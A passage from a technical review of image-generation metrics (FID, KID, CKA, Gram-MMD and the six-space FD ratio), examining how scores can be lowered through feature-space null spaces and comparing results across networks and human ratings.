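The score is 1 when the two tables of similarities are identical up to a scale factor, and the researchers multiply it by 100. On ConvNeXt, StyleGAN-XL scored 98.24, 62.53 and 70.52 at the first, third and fourth depths, and BigGAN scored 96.08, 58.76 and 68.86. The averages, 77.10 and 74.57, correctly rank StyleGAN-XL above BigGAN, and no single depth dominates the average.

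CKA is a doubtful measure of distance between sets. It compares the fifth real image's similarities to the other real images with the fifth generated image's similarities to the other generated images, although nothing connects the two images, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they paired them. CKA can also be high for unrelated sets. If every image is similar only to itself, the similarity matrices $K$ and $L$ are both the identity matrix and CKA is 1, whatever the images show. A Gaussian kernel approaches this case as it gets narrower, and Yang and colleagues set its width to a fraction of the typical distance between images. This may partly explain why all three GANs averaged between 97.85 and 99.53 out of 100 on ViT.

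### Combining levels and keeping positions

In *Compound Fréchet Inception Distance for Quality Assessment of GAN Created Images*, Nunn, Khadivi and Samavi (2021) computed a Fréchet distance at each of Inception's first, second and last pooling layers. They did not average over spatial positions at the first two, so a covariance matrix for the first layer would have about 58 billion distinct entries. They rescaled the three distances by the number of features to make them comparable, since the first layer has 167 times as many features as the last.

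The researchers then damaged pictures in four ways. As Gaussian noise increased, the first- and second-layer distances rose steadily, while ordinary FID barely rose in one example and levelled off in another. Under blur, FID responded most and the first-layer distance hardly moved. Spiral warping affected the second-layer distance most in a picture with a smooth background, but FID most in a busy one. The examples suggest that no single layer detects every kind of damage. The researchers also claim that combining the layers agrees better with human evaluation, but they collected no human ratings.

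The final score is the largest of the three distances. This is risky because scaling by the number of features does not correct for the size of the activations. If one layer's activations are much larger than the others', its distance will usually be the largest, whatever is wrong with the images.

Spatial FID, in use since 2021, keeps information about positions with less computation. It uses seven unaveraged channels from a 17 by 17 grid in the middle of Inception, which gives $7 \times 17 \times 17 = 2{,}023$ numbers, close to FID's 2,048. Misplaced parts in a picture change these numbers directly, but seven channels cover only a few of the patterns that the network has learned at that depth.

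### Flooded streets and four Inception layers

*Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (Zhou, Luccioni and colleagues, 2019) compared human judgement with FID and KID computed at all four Inception layers. The researchers used a generator that adds flooding to street photographs, and made 500 images from 25 photographs in 20 styles. Evaluators sorted 25 real and 25 generated images into real and fake without a time limit, and a style's score was based on how often people took its images for real. The table gives the correlation between these scores and each style's FID and KID at each layer, where 1 is perfect agreement, with 95% intervals for the two later layers.

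| Inception layer | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| 64 features | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| 192 features | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| 768 features | 0.433 (0.390 to 0.476) | 0.432 (0.389 to 0.475) |
| 2,048 features | 0.407 (0.366 to 0.448) | 0.367 (0.322 to 0.412) |

The two early layers were almost useless for this task. The 768-feature layer did slightly better than the usual one, but the intervals overlap for both scores. The intervals are also too narrow for a general conclusion, because the researchers resampled the images but not the styles. The correlation appears to rest on only 20 styles, so it would have to exceed about 0.44 to differ reliably from zero.

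Zhou and colleagues attribute the small advantage of the 768 features to the auxiliary classifier, an extra set of category outputs that branches off partway through Inception and helps train the earlier layers. The 768 features feed this branch, and they suggest that its training signal keeps the features less tied to ImageNet. But the branch is trained on the same ImageNet categories as the rest of the network, so a simpler explanation is that features further from the final output are less specialised. Neither explanation accounts for the failure of the earliest layers, which are the least specialised of all. The realism of a flooded street probably depends on where the water lies and what it reflects, which the 64 averages of tiny patterns from an early layer can't express.

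### From features to class probabilities

The Inception Score goes one step beyond the last pooling layer. It uses the category probabilities, which the network computes from its category scores $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Converting the scores to probabilities discards most differences between images that the network confidently puts in the same category. With three categories, the scores (8, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 2) are 2.83 apart, but both give the first category a probability of 99.7%, and the probabilities are only 0.003 apart. The scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are only 1.41 apart, but their probabilities are 0.51 apart. Probabilities therefore mostly reflect differences that move an image from one category to another.

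Those differences may be useful on images like the training data. But ImageNet has categories for four-poster beds and table lamps and none for bedrooms, so a bedroom's label can depend on which piece of furniture is most prominent. The Inception Score can then be higher for flawed images than for real ones. If the network confidently labelled every real bedroom "four-poster", the real photographs would score 1, the minimum, while a generator's flawed bedrooms would score 2 if the network confidently split them evenly between two categories.

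This account fits the bedroom results of Xu and colleagues, in which the Inception and Mode Scores improved as GAN images replaced real ones, while distances between features correctly got worse. The scores and the distances both used the same ResNet-34, so the choice of network can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the network's convolutional features are "much more general" than its category probabilities.

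The Inception Score's lack of a reference set probably doesn't fully explain its failure, because the Mode Score uses the real images and also failed. Neither score detected copying, either. When Xu and colleagues put training images into the evaluated set, distances computed on features showed a growing gap between training and held-out images, but the two scores did not.

The experiment changed the layer and the formula together. Computing MMD on both the probabilities and the features would have isolated the effect of the layer.

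### Gram matrices as a description of texture

Averaging a channel over positions records how strongly a pattern occurs. A Gram matrix also records which patterns occur together. Napolitano and Nguyen build a score on it, Gram-MMD, to measure texture that scores on late layers may miss. If a layer has $d$ channels and $P$ positions (or patches, in a transformer), and the matrix $F$ has a row for each channel and a column for each position, the Gram matrix is

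$$G = \frac{1}{P} F F^{\mathsf T} .$$

Suppose one channel responds to vertical lines and another to horizontal lines, at four positions. In a picture of crosses, both channels are 1 at the first two positions and 0 elsewhere. In a picture with the lines apart, the vertical channel is 1 at the first two positions and the horizontal channel is 1 at the last two. Both channels average 0.5 in both pictures, so average pooling can't tell them apart. The Gram matrices differ:

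$$G_{\text{crosses}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{apart}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Rearranging the positions changes neither matrix, so the description ignores layout.

The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Keep the upper half of the symmetric matrix, including the diagonal, as a list of $d(d+1)/2$ numbers.
2. Standardise each number with the mean and standard deviation of the real reference images.
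3. Compute MMD between the two sets of lists with the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2}$.

A layer of DINOv2's base version has 768 channels, which gives 295,296 numbers per image, more than the 196,608 pixel values of a 256 by 256 colour picture. MMD doesn't need a covariance matrix, so the score can still be computed, but the advantage of having few features is lost. Napolitano and Nguyen tried to reduce the number of features with standard methods and got poor results.

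### Searching 780 configurations

To choose a layer, Napolitano and Nguyen applied 20 kinds of distortion, each at 10 levels of strength, to 50 photographs from COCO. They tested 780 configurations, combining 78 layers from five networks with ten values of the kernel setting $\gamma$. The layers came from two autoencoders used in image generators (17 from the encoder of Stable Diffusion and 16 from DC-AE), DINOv2 (14), VGG-19 (18) and the network behind LPIPS (13). A good score should rise with every level of distortion, so they rated each configuration by how consistently its score did so.

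DC-AE supplied 11 of the best 20 configurations and the Stable Diffusion encoder four or five. Both did better at deeper layers. DINOv2 was less consistent, but did well between layers 4 and 8. VGG-19 tended to do better at its earlier layers and appeared once in the top 20, while the LPIPS network didn't appear at all. Using an early layer for texture is therefore a poor general rule. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the picture from its last layer, so even its deep layers must retain fine detail, whereas a classifier can discard it.

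The best $\gamma$ was usually one to ten times the value given by a common rule, $\gamma_{\text{med}} = 1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the median squared distance between reference images. Above that range, only nearly identical images counted as similar. Napolitano and Nguyen kept three configurations for further tests: layer 5 of DINOv2, layer 12 of DC-AE and layer 13 of the Stable Diffusion encoder.

### Gram-MMD against human ratings

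The first test used KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 damaged photographs that people had rated for quality. Napolitano and Nguyen sorted the photographs by rating into 125 groups of 81 and measured each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs. All three configurations followed the ratings more closely than CMMD, an MMD with a Gaussian kernel on CLIP's final image features.

The comparison favours Gram-MMD in two ways. The 20 distortions in the search match 20 of the 25 kinds in KADID-10k, so the researchers effectively selected Gram-MMD's layers for this kind of test. They also tuned $\gamma$ for Gram-MMD but fixed it at 0.005 for CMMD.

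The second test is closer to how such scores are used in practice. RAISE contains 480 generated images, and at least 23 people rated the realness of each from 0 to 100 after being told to ignore its content. Napolitano and Nguyen sorted the images into 24 groups of 20. Gram-MMD fell as the ratings rose, as it should. CMMD fell only up to a rating of about 60, then tended to rise. Napolitano and Nguyen think this is because CLIP's features mostly reflect what the pictures show once images look realistic enough.

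*TRIG* repeats the test and adds a study in which 24 people made 4,800 choices between pairs of images, picking the one with the more realistic texture. The images came from ImageNet generators, with about nine sources judging by the reported coefficients. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, where −1 is ideal.

| Score | RAISE | ImageNet generators |
|---|---|---|
| FID | +0.269 | +0.467 |
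| CMMD | +0.044 | −0.683 |
| Gram-MMD on DINOv2 | −0.688 | −0.600 |
| Gram-MMD on DC-AE | −0.743 | −0.283 |

The rerun confirms Gram-MMD's advantage on RAISE but not on the ImageNet generators, where CMMD and the DINOv2 version of Gram-MMD did about equally well, with overlapping intervals. The DC-AE version did much worse, even though its network had dominated the search, so doing well at ordering artificial damage evidently didn't guarantee a good ordering of generators.

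The choice of network also changed individual rankings. Of the 12 generators in *TRIG*, StyleGAN-XL ranked first with Gram-MMD on DC-AE and third with Gram-MMD on DINOv2. *TRIG*'s own texture score ranked it second from last, even though Gram-MMD also measures texture.

### Street scenes and cars

The last experiment in *Gram-MMD* compares each of two image sets with 1,000 real street scenes from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving car research. The two sets are Virtual KITTI 2, which contains computer-rendered street scenes that imitate KITTI, and Stanford Cars, which contains real photographs of cars in varied settings.

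| Score | Rendered street scenes | Real car photographs | Rendered ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-MMD (DC-AE, layer 12) | 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.65 × 10⁻¹¹ | 96.7 |
| CMMD | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.96 |

By CMMD, the rendered scenes are slightly nearer to KITTI than the car photographs are. Napolitano and Nguyen call this an inversion, because the photographs are real and the rendered scenes aren't. It would be an error if the score were supposed to measure realism, but a distance between distributions measures how well a set matches the reference set. A generator trained on KITTI that produced only close-ups of parked cars would have failed, however real each picture looked. The gap in CMMD is also only about 4%, and without error bars it is hard to know whether it would hold for a new sample of images.

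Gram-MMD gives the ranking that Napolitano and Nguyen wanted, but its driving scores are too small to fit the kernel as they describe it. Under the rule for $\gamma_{\text{med}}$, a typical pair of reference images has a kernel value of $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. MMD adds and subtracts averages of such values, so random differences between samples should show up long before the ninth decimal place. In *M3-Score*, which uses a similar kernel, a value of 0.073 was 342 standard deviations above what random relabelling of the images produced. One standard deviation was therefore about 0.0002 with 500 images per set, and would be about 0.0001 with 1,000. In *TRIG*, even two sets of real ImageNet photographs had a Gram-MMD of about 0.016 on DC-AE, which is millions of times larger than the driving scores.

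One possible explanation is that $\gamma$ was far too small for the standardised lists. Every kernel value would then be close to 1, with $k(x,y) \approx 1 - \gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2$, and the MMD formula would reduce to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx 2\gamma\,\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average lists of the two sets. The spread of each set cancels out. But Napolitano and Nguyen explain their result by spread, arguing that the car photographs vary in texture about as much as KITTI does. In this case $\gamma$ would also cancel from the ratio of the two scores, which would explain why they found the same order at every $\gamma$ they tested. The ratio of 97 would then mean that the average texture of the rendered scenes was about ten times as far from KITTI's as that of the car photographs.

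Even that reading depends on the calculation's precision. Computers often store numbers with a relative error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. When the kernel values are close to 1, this error is larger than both scores, so a difference of $10^{-11}$ would be meaningful only if the software used higher precision. Napolitano and Nguyen could have checked this by splitting the KITTI images in two and scoring one half against the other, but they report no such baseline. Without it, the car photographs' score may be indistinguishable from zero, in which case dividing by it can produce almost any ratio.

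## What a single feature space misses, and the case for using several

A score computed from one network can improve while the images look the same, because a generator only has to match whatever that network responds to. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) measures how much FID can improve this way, and uses the term "perceptual null space" for changes that alter the score without visibly changing the images.

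### Lowering FID by reselecting images

They kept the same generators, all versions of StyleGAN2, and changed only which generated images they evaluated. In their simplest test, they took Inception's most probable category for each of 50,000 real images and counted how often each category occurred. They then drew generated images, discarding any whose category was already full, until the counts matched. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets, for example from 5.30 to 4.70 on faces from Flickr. The Fréchet distance on CLIP features fell by at most 2.1%.

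A stronger version used all 2,048 Inception features instead of the category counts:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate images.
2. Give each candidate a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted mean and covariance of the features give the lowest possible FID.
3. Draw 50,000 images from the candidates, using the weights as probabilities.

The table shows how much the Fréchet distance then changed in four feature spaces. Only Inception's features guided the selection.

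| Images | FID before | FID after | Inception | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from Flickr | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

The gain from reweighting images shrinks as the network's training gets further from ImageNet classification. ResNet-50 learned the same categories as Inception, SwAV learned from ImageNet without labels, and CLIP learned from captioned web images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared the images with the largest and smallest weights and found similar proportions of realistic pictures and obvious failures in both groups. KID fell as much as FID, although the weights were not optimised for it.

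Reselection can make a set of images a better match without making any image better. Suppose that a hat moves one feature from 0 to $a$, and that 30% of real portraits but only 10% of generated ones include a hat. The Fréchet distance on that feature is

$$(0.3 - 0.1)^2a^2 + \big(\sqrt{0.21} - \sqrt{0.09}\big)^2a^2 \approx 0.065\,a^2 .$$

About 25,000 of the 250,000 candidates have hats. Choosing 15,000 of them and 35,000 without hats brings the distance to 0. The new set has the right share of hats, so it matches the real one better and the fall in FID is justified. But the quality of each face is unchanged, so a 60% fall in FID does not mean the generator is 60% better.

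CLIP features can reflect a visible difference in quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN at similar FID. Projected FastGAN's faces had more distortions, and the two models' CLIP distances differed by about 40%. This is evidence against the objection that CLIP features are simply less sensitive than Inception features, so that a 4% fall means more in CLIP space.

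*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* selected generated images so that the categories Inception ranked highest for them matched those of the real images. As the number of top categories matched per image increased from one, FID fell quickly at first, then levelled off a little above the value from matching all of Inception's features. The same distance computed on CLIP features hardly changed. Matching categories from the middle of Inception's ranking lowered FID much less. So a large part of FID depends on which few ImageNet objects appear together, and in portraits these are typically accessories such as seat belts and bow ties.

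Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing settings of one model. They advise checking any FID improvement in the feature space of a network not trained on ImageNet, especially when the generator used an ImageNet-trained network.

### Which directions make up the distance

Reselection shows that FID can move a long way for unimportant reasons, but not what makes up the FID of an ordinary generator. Lee and Kim worked this out in October 2026. The Fréchet distance is the average squared distance that points travel when the best possible map $T$ carries the Gaussian fitted to the real features onto the one fitted to the generated features. The part of the distance that lies along a direction $w$ of length 1 is

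$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = w^{\mathsf T} M w, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\big[(x - T(x))(x - T(x))^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

Suppose there are two features, and the generator's mean is off by 3 on one and by 1 on the other, with equal covariances. The distance is $9 + 1 = 10$. The two features account for 90% and 10% of it, but the single direction $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$ accounts for all of it. Lee and Kim look for the directions with the largest shares, so the 24% they report for Stable Diffusion 1.5 against COCO is the most that any single direction could account for. The next two directions account for 3.8% and 2.5%. An equal split over 2,048 directions would give each about 0.05%.

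To name the directions, they wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and used CLIP to find the photographs that best fitted each side. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a direction for each concept. A combination of these concept directions, dominated by simple composition, matched the main direction fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match). The second direction mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, and its match was weaker, at 0.49. The generated images differ from COCO in their average along the main direction. Along the second direction, they have the same average but only 0.56 times the variance.

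Because simple composition is also the largest contributor on DINOv2 features, a second feature space would not have removed this part of the score.

The choice of network changed the outcome much more for video. Lee and Kim distorted real clips in two ways, applying either the same distortion to every frame or a new one to each frame, which makes the clip flicker. They then measured how much of the flickering clips' distance from the originals lay along the main direction of the distortion and how much along that of the flicker. For motion blur, the shares were 33% and 2% with features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. They were 6% and 47% with VideoMAE-v2, which learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of videos. A developer who used only I3D could miss most of the flicker.

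### The Fréchet distance as a training objective

Null spaces matter more when a generator is trained directly on the score. The Fréchet distance is differentiable, but a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, and backpropagating through all of them at every training step would take far too much compute. A batch of 1,024 contains fewer images than Inception has features, so its covariance matrix is a poor estimate.

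Yang and colleagues, who introduced the FD ratio, solved this problem in April 2026 by separating the images that supply the statistics from the images that supply the gradient. They keep running averages of the mean $\mu$ and of the second moment $S$, the average product of each pair of features:

$$\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad S_t = \beta S_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,S_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_t = S_t - \mu_t\mu_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

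With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the estimate, and the gradient flows only through the current batch. The real images are used only once, to compute their mean and covariance before training.

Before this training, pMF-B, a small generator that produces an ImageNet picture in one step, had an FID of 3.31. Training on the statistics of single batches worsened its FID to 3.84. Training on the running averages lowered it to 0.81, and the largest models reached 0.72. Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, so by this measure the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are.

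A score below the validation set's 1.68 cannot mean that generated images are better than photographs. If the validation set is a fair sample of the same distribution as the training set, a perfect generator would also score about 1.68. A score far below that shows only that the generator has matched the training set's Inception statistics unusually closely.

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 participants. Each vote compared two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category, and the participant chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The strongest generator in the study, with an FID of 0.77, won less often than real photographs did. In all three model families, participants preferred the generators tuned on the Fréchet distance to the originals, so the tuning produced a visible improvement. But all the tuned generators in the study had been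 trained on three feature spaces at once, so the votes don't show whether people would prefer them to generators tuned on Inception alone.

### The FD ratio averaged over six spaces

Yang and colleagues propose averaging the FD ratio over six feature spaces:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i} .$$

The six networks are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, a newer network trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. Real validation images score exactly 1. Before any tuning, pMF-B scores 13.70, although its FID is only about twice that of the validation images.

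The six-space average separates generators that FID scores almost equally. A one-step drifting generator and MAR-H, a larger multi-step model, have FIDs of 1.53 and 1.56 but six-space averages of 10.92 and 5.61. The best generator that Yang and colleagues tuned at 256 by 256 pixels has a six-space average of 1.89, consistent with participants' votes, which also showed a remaining gap to real photographs.

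### Tuning in one space and checking in another

The same paper directly tests whether gains in one feature space generalise. Yang and colleagues tuned copies of pMF-B on different networks and computed the FD ratio of each copy in all six spaces. No copy was tuned on CLIP, so CLIP is held out for every row of the table.

| Network used for tuning | Ratio on Inception | Ratio on DINOv2 | Ratio on MAE | Ratio on CLIP (held out) | Six-space average |
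|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Tuning on Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Tuning on SigLIP cut the CLIP ratio by 53%, but SigLIP and CLIP both learned by matching images with text and probably share many of the same biases, so this is weaker evidence that the gains generalise than it seems. MAE and DINOv2 were trained without text, and their results in the table also support the idea. Tuning on MAE cut the CLIP ratio by 43%, and tuning on SigLIP cut the DINOv2 ratio by 58%, compared with 26% for tuning on Inception.

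Tuning on SigLIP also more than doubled the Inception ratio, giving an FID of 7.71. Yang and colleagues judged from the samples that tuning on the newer networks gave better object structure than tuning on Inception, despite the higher FID. But part of the worse FID may reflect a real fault. The SigLIP-tuned generator has an Inception Score of 399, compared with 232 for validation photographs, so its images may be more typical of their categories than real photographs are.

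The six-space average is a weaker test than the CLIP column because it includes the spaces used for tuning. The generator tuned on three networks averages 4.20 across all six spaces, with 3.29 on those three networks and 5.10 on the other three. The generator that averages 1.89 has 1.09 and 2.69 on the same two groups. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains on the same three networks and reports a separate average over the held-out three, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, alongside the six-space average.

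Whether tuning on Inception generalises depends on the generator. Tuning lowered the six-space average for every size of two model families, but raised it for every size of JiT, a family of multi-step models. For the smallest JiT, the average rose from 15.65 to 22.48 while FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76. This comparison is a little unfair to the tuned JiT models, which make an image in one step, whereas the originals take 50. When run in one step, the untuned medium-sized JiT produced almost pure noise, with an average of 214.75.

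Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the Inception scores by using a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09 and its Inception Score reached 660, but its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. Its six-space average was 50.66.

### One pattern added to every image

*AdvFD*, from August 2026, gave the clearest example of the null space. It froze pMF-B and learned a fixed perturbation to add to its images, optimized only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, but the images acquired visible high-frequency artefacts, whereas reselecting images had left the images themselves unchanged.

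The same thing happens gradually during ordinary training. When the smallest JiT model was trained on Inception features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Tuning on several frozen networks only delays the problem. With longer training, the FID of a JiT model tuned on SigLIP, Inception and MAE rose from 1.00 to 1.71, and its six-space average rose from 5.53 to 7.70.

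The paper's remedy is to add a network and alternate between training it to enlarge the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and training the generator to shrink that distance. The network could enlarge the distance by multiplying its features by a constant, so the method first rescales the features so that those of real images have an identity covariance matrix. On the medium-sized JiT model, the average over the three held-out spaces fell from 5.46 to 3.20. Adding the same network but keeping it frozen made the results worse, which supports the paper's view that a fixed target is the problem.

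### The case for several spaces, and the objections

These experiments support reporting distances in more than one feature space. A generator can lower its distance in one space by exploiting that network's null space, but this is unlikely to work equally well in networks trained on other images for other tasks. In every example above, another space either gave a worse score for the quality loss that FID missed or showed a smaller gain than FID did. Large disagreement between spaces is also a useful sign that a developer should look at the images.

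The choice of spaces is still arbitrary. Yang and colleagues describe their six networks as spanning different kinds of training, but two of them learned by matching images with text. They list ConvNeXt-v2 as self-supervised, although, judging by the released model's name, it was later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, which Inception was also trained on. Replacing CLIP with a second network like MAE would change the averages and perhaps the ranking.

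The ranking of generators can also depend on how the six ratios are averaged. SigLIP and CLIP together contribute 66% of the untuned generator's total and Inception contributes 2%, because real validation images lie very close to the training set in the SigLIP and CLIP spaces. The arithmetic mean for pMF-B is 10.81 after tuning on Inception and 8.47 after tuning on DINOv2, so DINOv2 tuning looks clearly better. The geometric mean, which treats halving any ratio as equally valuable, reverses the order, with 5.3 for Inception tuning and 5.8 for DINOv2 tuning. Nobody has asked people to compare these two generators, so there is no independent reason to prefer either mean. Publishing the six ratios separately avoids the choice.

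The right feature space can depend heavily on the kind of image. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned generators of liver and brain scans on the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces. They then used the generated scans to help train networks that outline tumours, and scored the networks' overlap with the correct outlines out of 100. On one set of liver scans, the overlap was 60.9 with images from the untuned generator, 55.8 after tuning on Inception and 64.5 after tuning on a network trained on abdominal scans. On brain scans, a network trained on biomedical images and text was best, ahead of one trained on brain scans. An Inception network retrained on medical images did worse than the ordinary one on two of the three collections. No one could have predicted this ranking from a fixed set of spaces chosen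 for ImageNet.

Adding networks also doesn't help detect faults that all of them ignore. Yang and colleagues expect that some imperfections in generated images escape every network they tested. One likely reason is that all six networks supply only their final features, as one vector per image. The search behind Gram-MMD found some of its best descriptions of texture in earlier layers. The three networks used for tuning also take images of 224 or 299 pixels a side, so a 512-pixel picture is shrunk and loses fine detail before the comparison.

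A held-out space can also become less informative with repeated use. Once every paper reports the same three held-out ratios, researchers will keep the methods that do well on them, and the three networks will gradually become targets too, even if no generator trains on them directly.

### Whether a pixel or wavelet score would detect the artefacts

None of the six spaces is pixel space. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *AdvFD* reports a pixel or wavelet score, and nobody seems to have computed one for the perturbed images or the generators tuned on Inception. But the Fréchet formula allows a prediction for the perturbed images.

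Suppose the same pattern $\delta$ is added to every generated image and no pixel is pushed outside its range. The covariance of the pixels does not change, and the mean moves by $\delta$. The Fréchet distance on pixels therefore changes by

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\,\delta^{\mathsf T}(\mu_r - \mu_g) .$$

The second term should be small for a fine pattern, because averages over thousands of photographs are smooth. It would matter only if the generator had a fixed pattern of its own that $\delta$ cancelled. For a 256 by 256 colour image whose values all move by 4 levels out of 255, the first term is about 48. The Fréchet wavelet distance (FWD) would rise by 1/256 of that, or 0.19, which is large compared with the 0.41 that the diffusion-based generator scored on celebrity faces. Both scores should therefore detect a perturbation of this strength, which lowered FID in the experiment.

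Artefacts that differ from image to image are harder to predict, because they change the covariance instead of the mean. If they add a variance of $\sigma^2$ in a direction where the real and generated images both vary by $v$, the distance grows by

$$\big(\sqrt{v + \sigma^2} - \sqrt{v}\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is 1 where photographs do not vary at all and 0.0025 where $v = 100$, so pixel scores are about 400 times more sensitive to an artefact in the first case. Photographs vary least in fine detail, so high-frequency artefacts should be easy to detect, but a badly formed face, whose errors lie in coarser structure, could add almost nothing to the score.

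The closest experimental evidence comes from the codes of an autoencoder, which record an image so that it can be reconstructed. Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, trained one-step ImageNet generators from scratch by comparing batches of real and generated images in different feature spaces. One feature network was trained to imitate Inception and another to imitate DINOv3. Two more learned, like MAE, to fill in the hidden 75% or 50% of each image. The table gives the finished generators' Fréchet distances in four spaces, whose scales differ.

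| Network used for training | Inception (FID) | CLIP | DINOv3 | Autoencoder codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, codes compared directly | 134.56 | 195.85 | 90.45 | 179.80 |
| Imitation of Inception | 4.88 | 78.19 | 68.84 | 510.26 |
| Imitation of DINOv3 | 3.60 | 17.07 | 43.87 | 129.31 |
| MAE, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 25.87 | 40.87 | 161.38 |
| MAE, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 31.02 | 57.48 | 127.34 |

The generator trained on the imitation of Inception has a better FID than the one trained on MAE with 75% hidden, but Van Assel and colleagues found its pictures substantially worse. It also scores worse in the other three spaces. The difference is largest in the autoencoder codes, where its distance is more than three times that of any other generator trained with a network. So a space that keeps low-level detail can reveal flaws that FID misses in a generator tuned to Inception.

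However, the codes also rank that generator far behind the one trained without any network, even though the latter has an FID of 134.56 and a CLIP distance more than twice as large. This evidence suggests that a low-level score is useful as a warning alongside scores from learned features, but unreliable as the only ranking. The codes are also a learned representation, so the result does not show how raw pixels or wavelets would perform.

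Marshall and colleagues come closer to a check that uses no trained network. After tuning generators in learned feature spaces, they also computed a Fréchet distance on radiomic features, which fixed formulas derive from the brightness, texture and shape of regions in a scan. This distance fell on all three collections, including from 69.19 to 4.37 on one set of liver scans and from 58.45 to 5.98 on brain scans, although KID did not improve on the brain scans. The gains from tuning carried over to a hand-designed space, but these generators had been tuned on medical networks and had no known artefacts for the score to detect.

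The missing experiment would be easy to run, because Yang and colleagues have released their code and tuned generators, and FWD needs no training. Computing FWD on generators tuned on Inception alone, on several networks, and on none, and asking people to compare the same generators, would show whether a fixed transform detects problems that the six networks miss.
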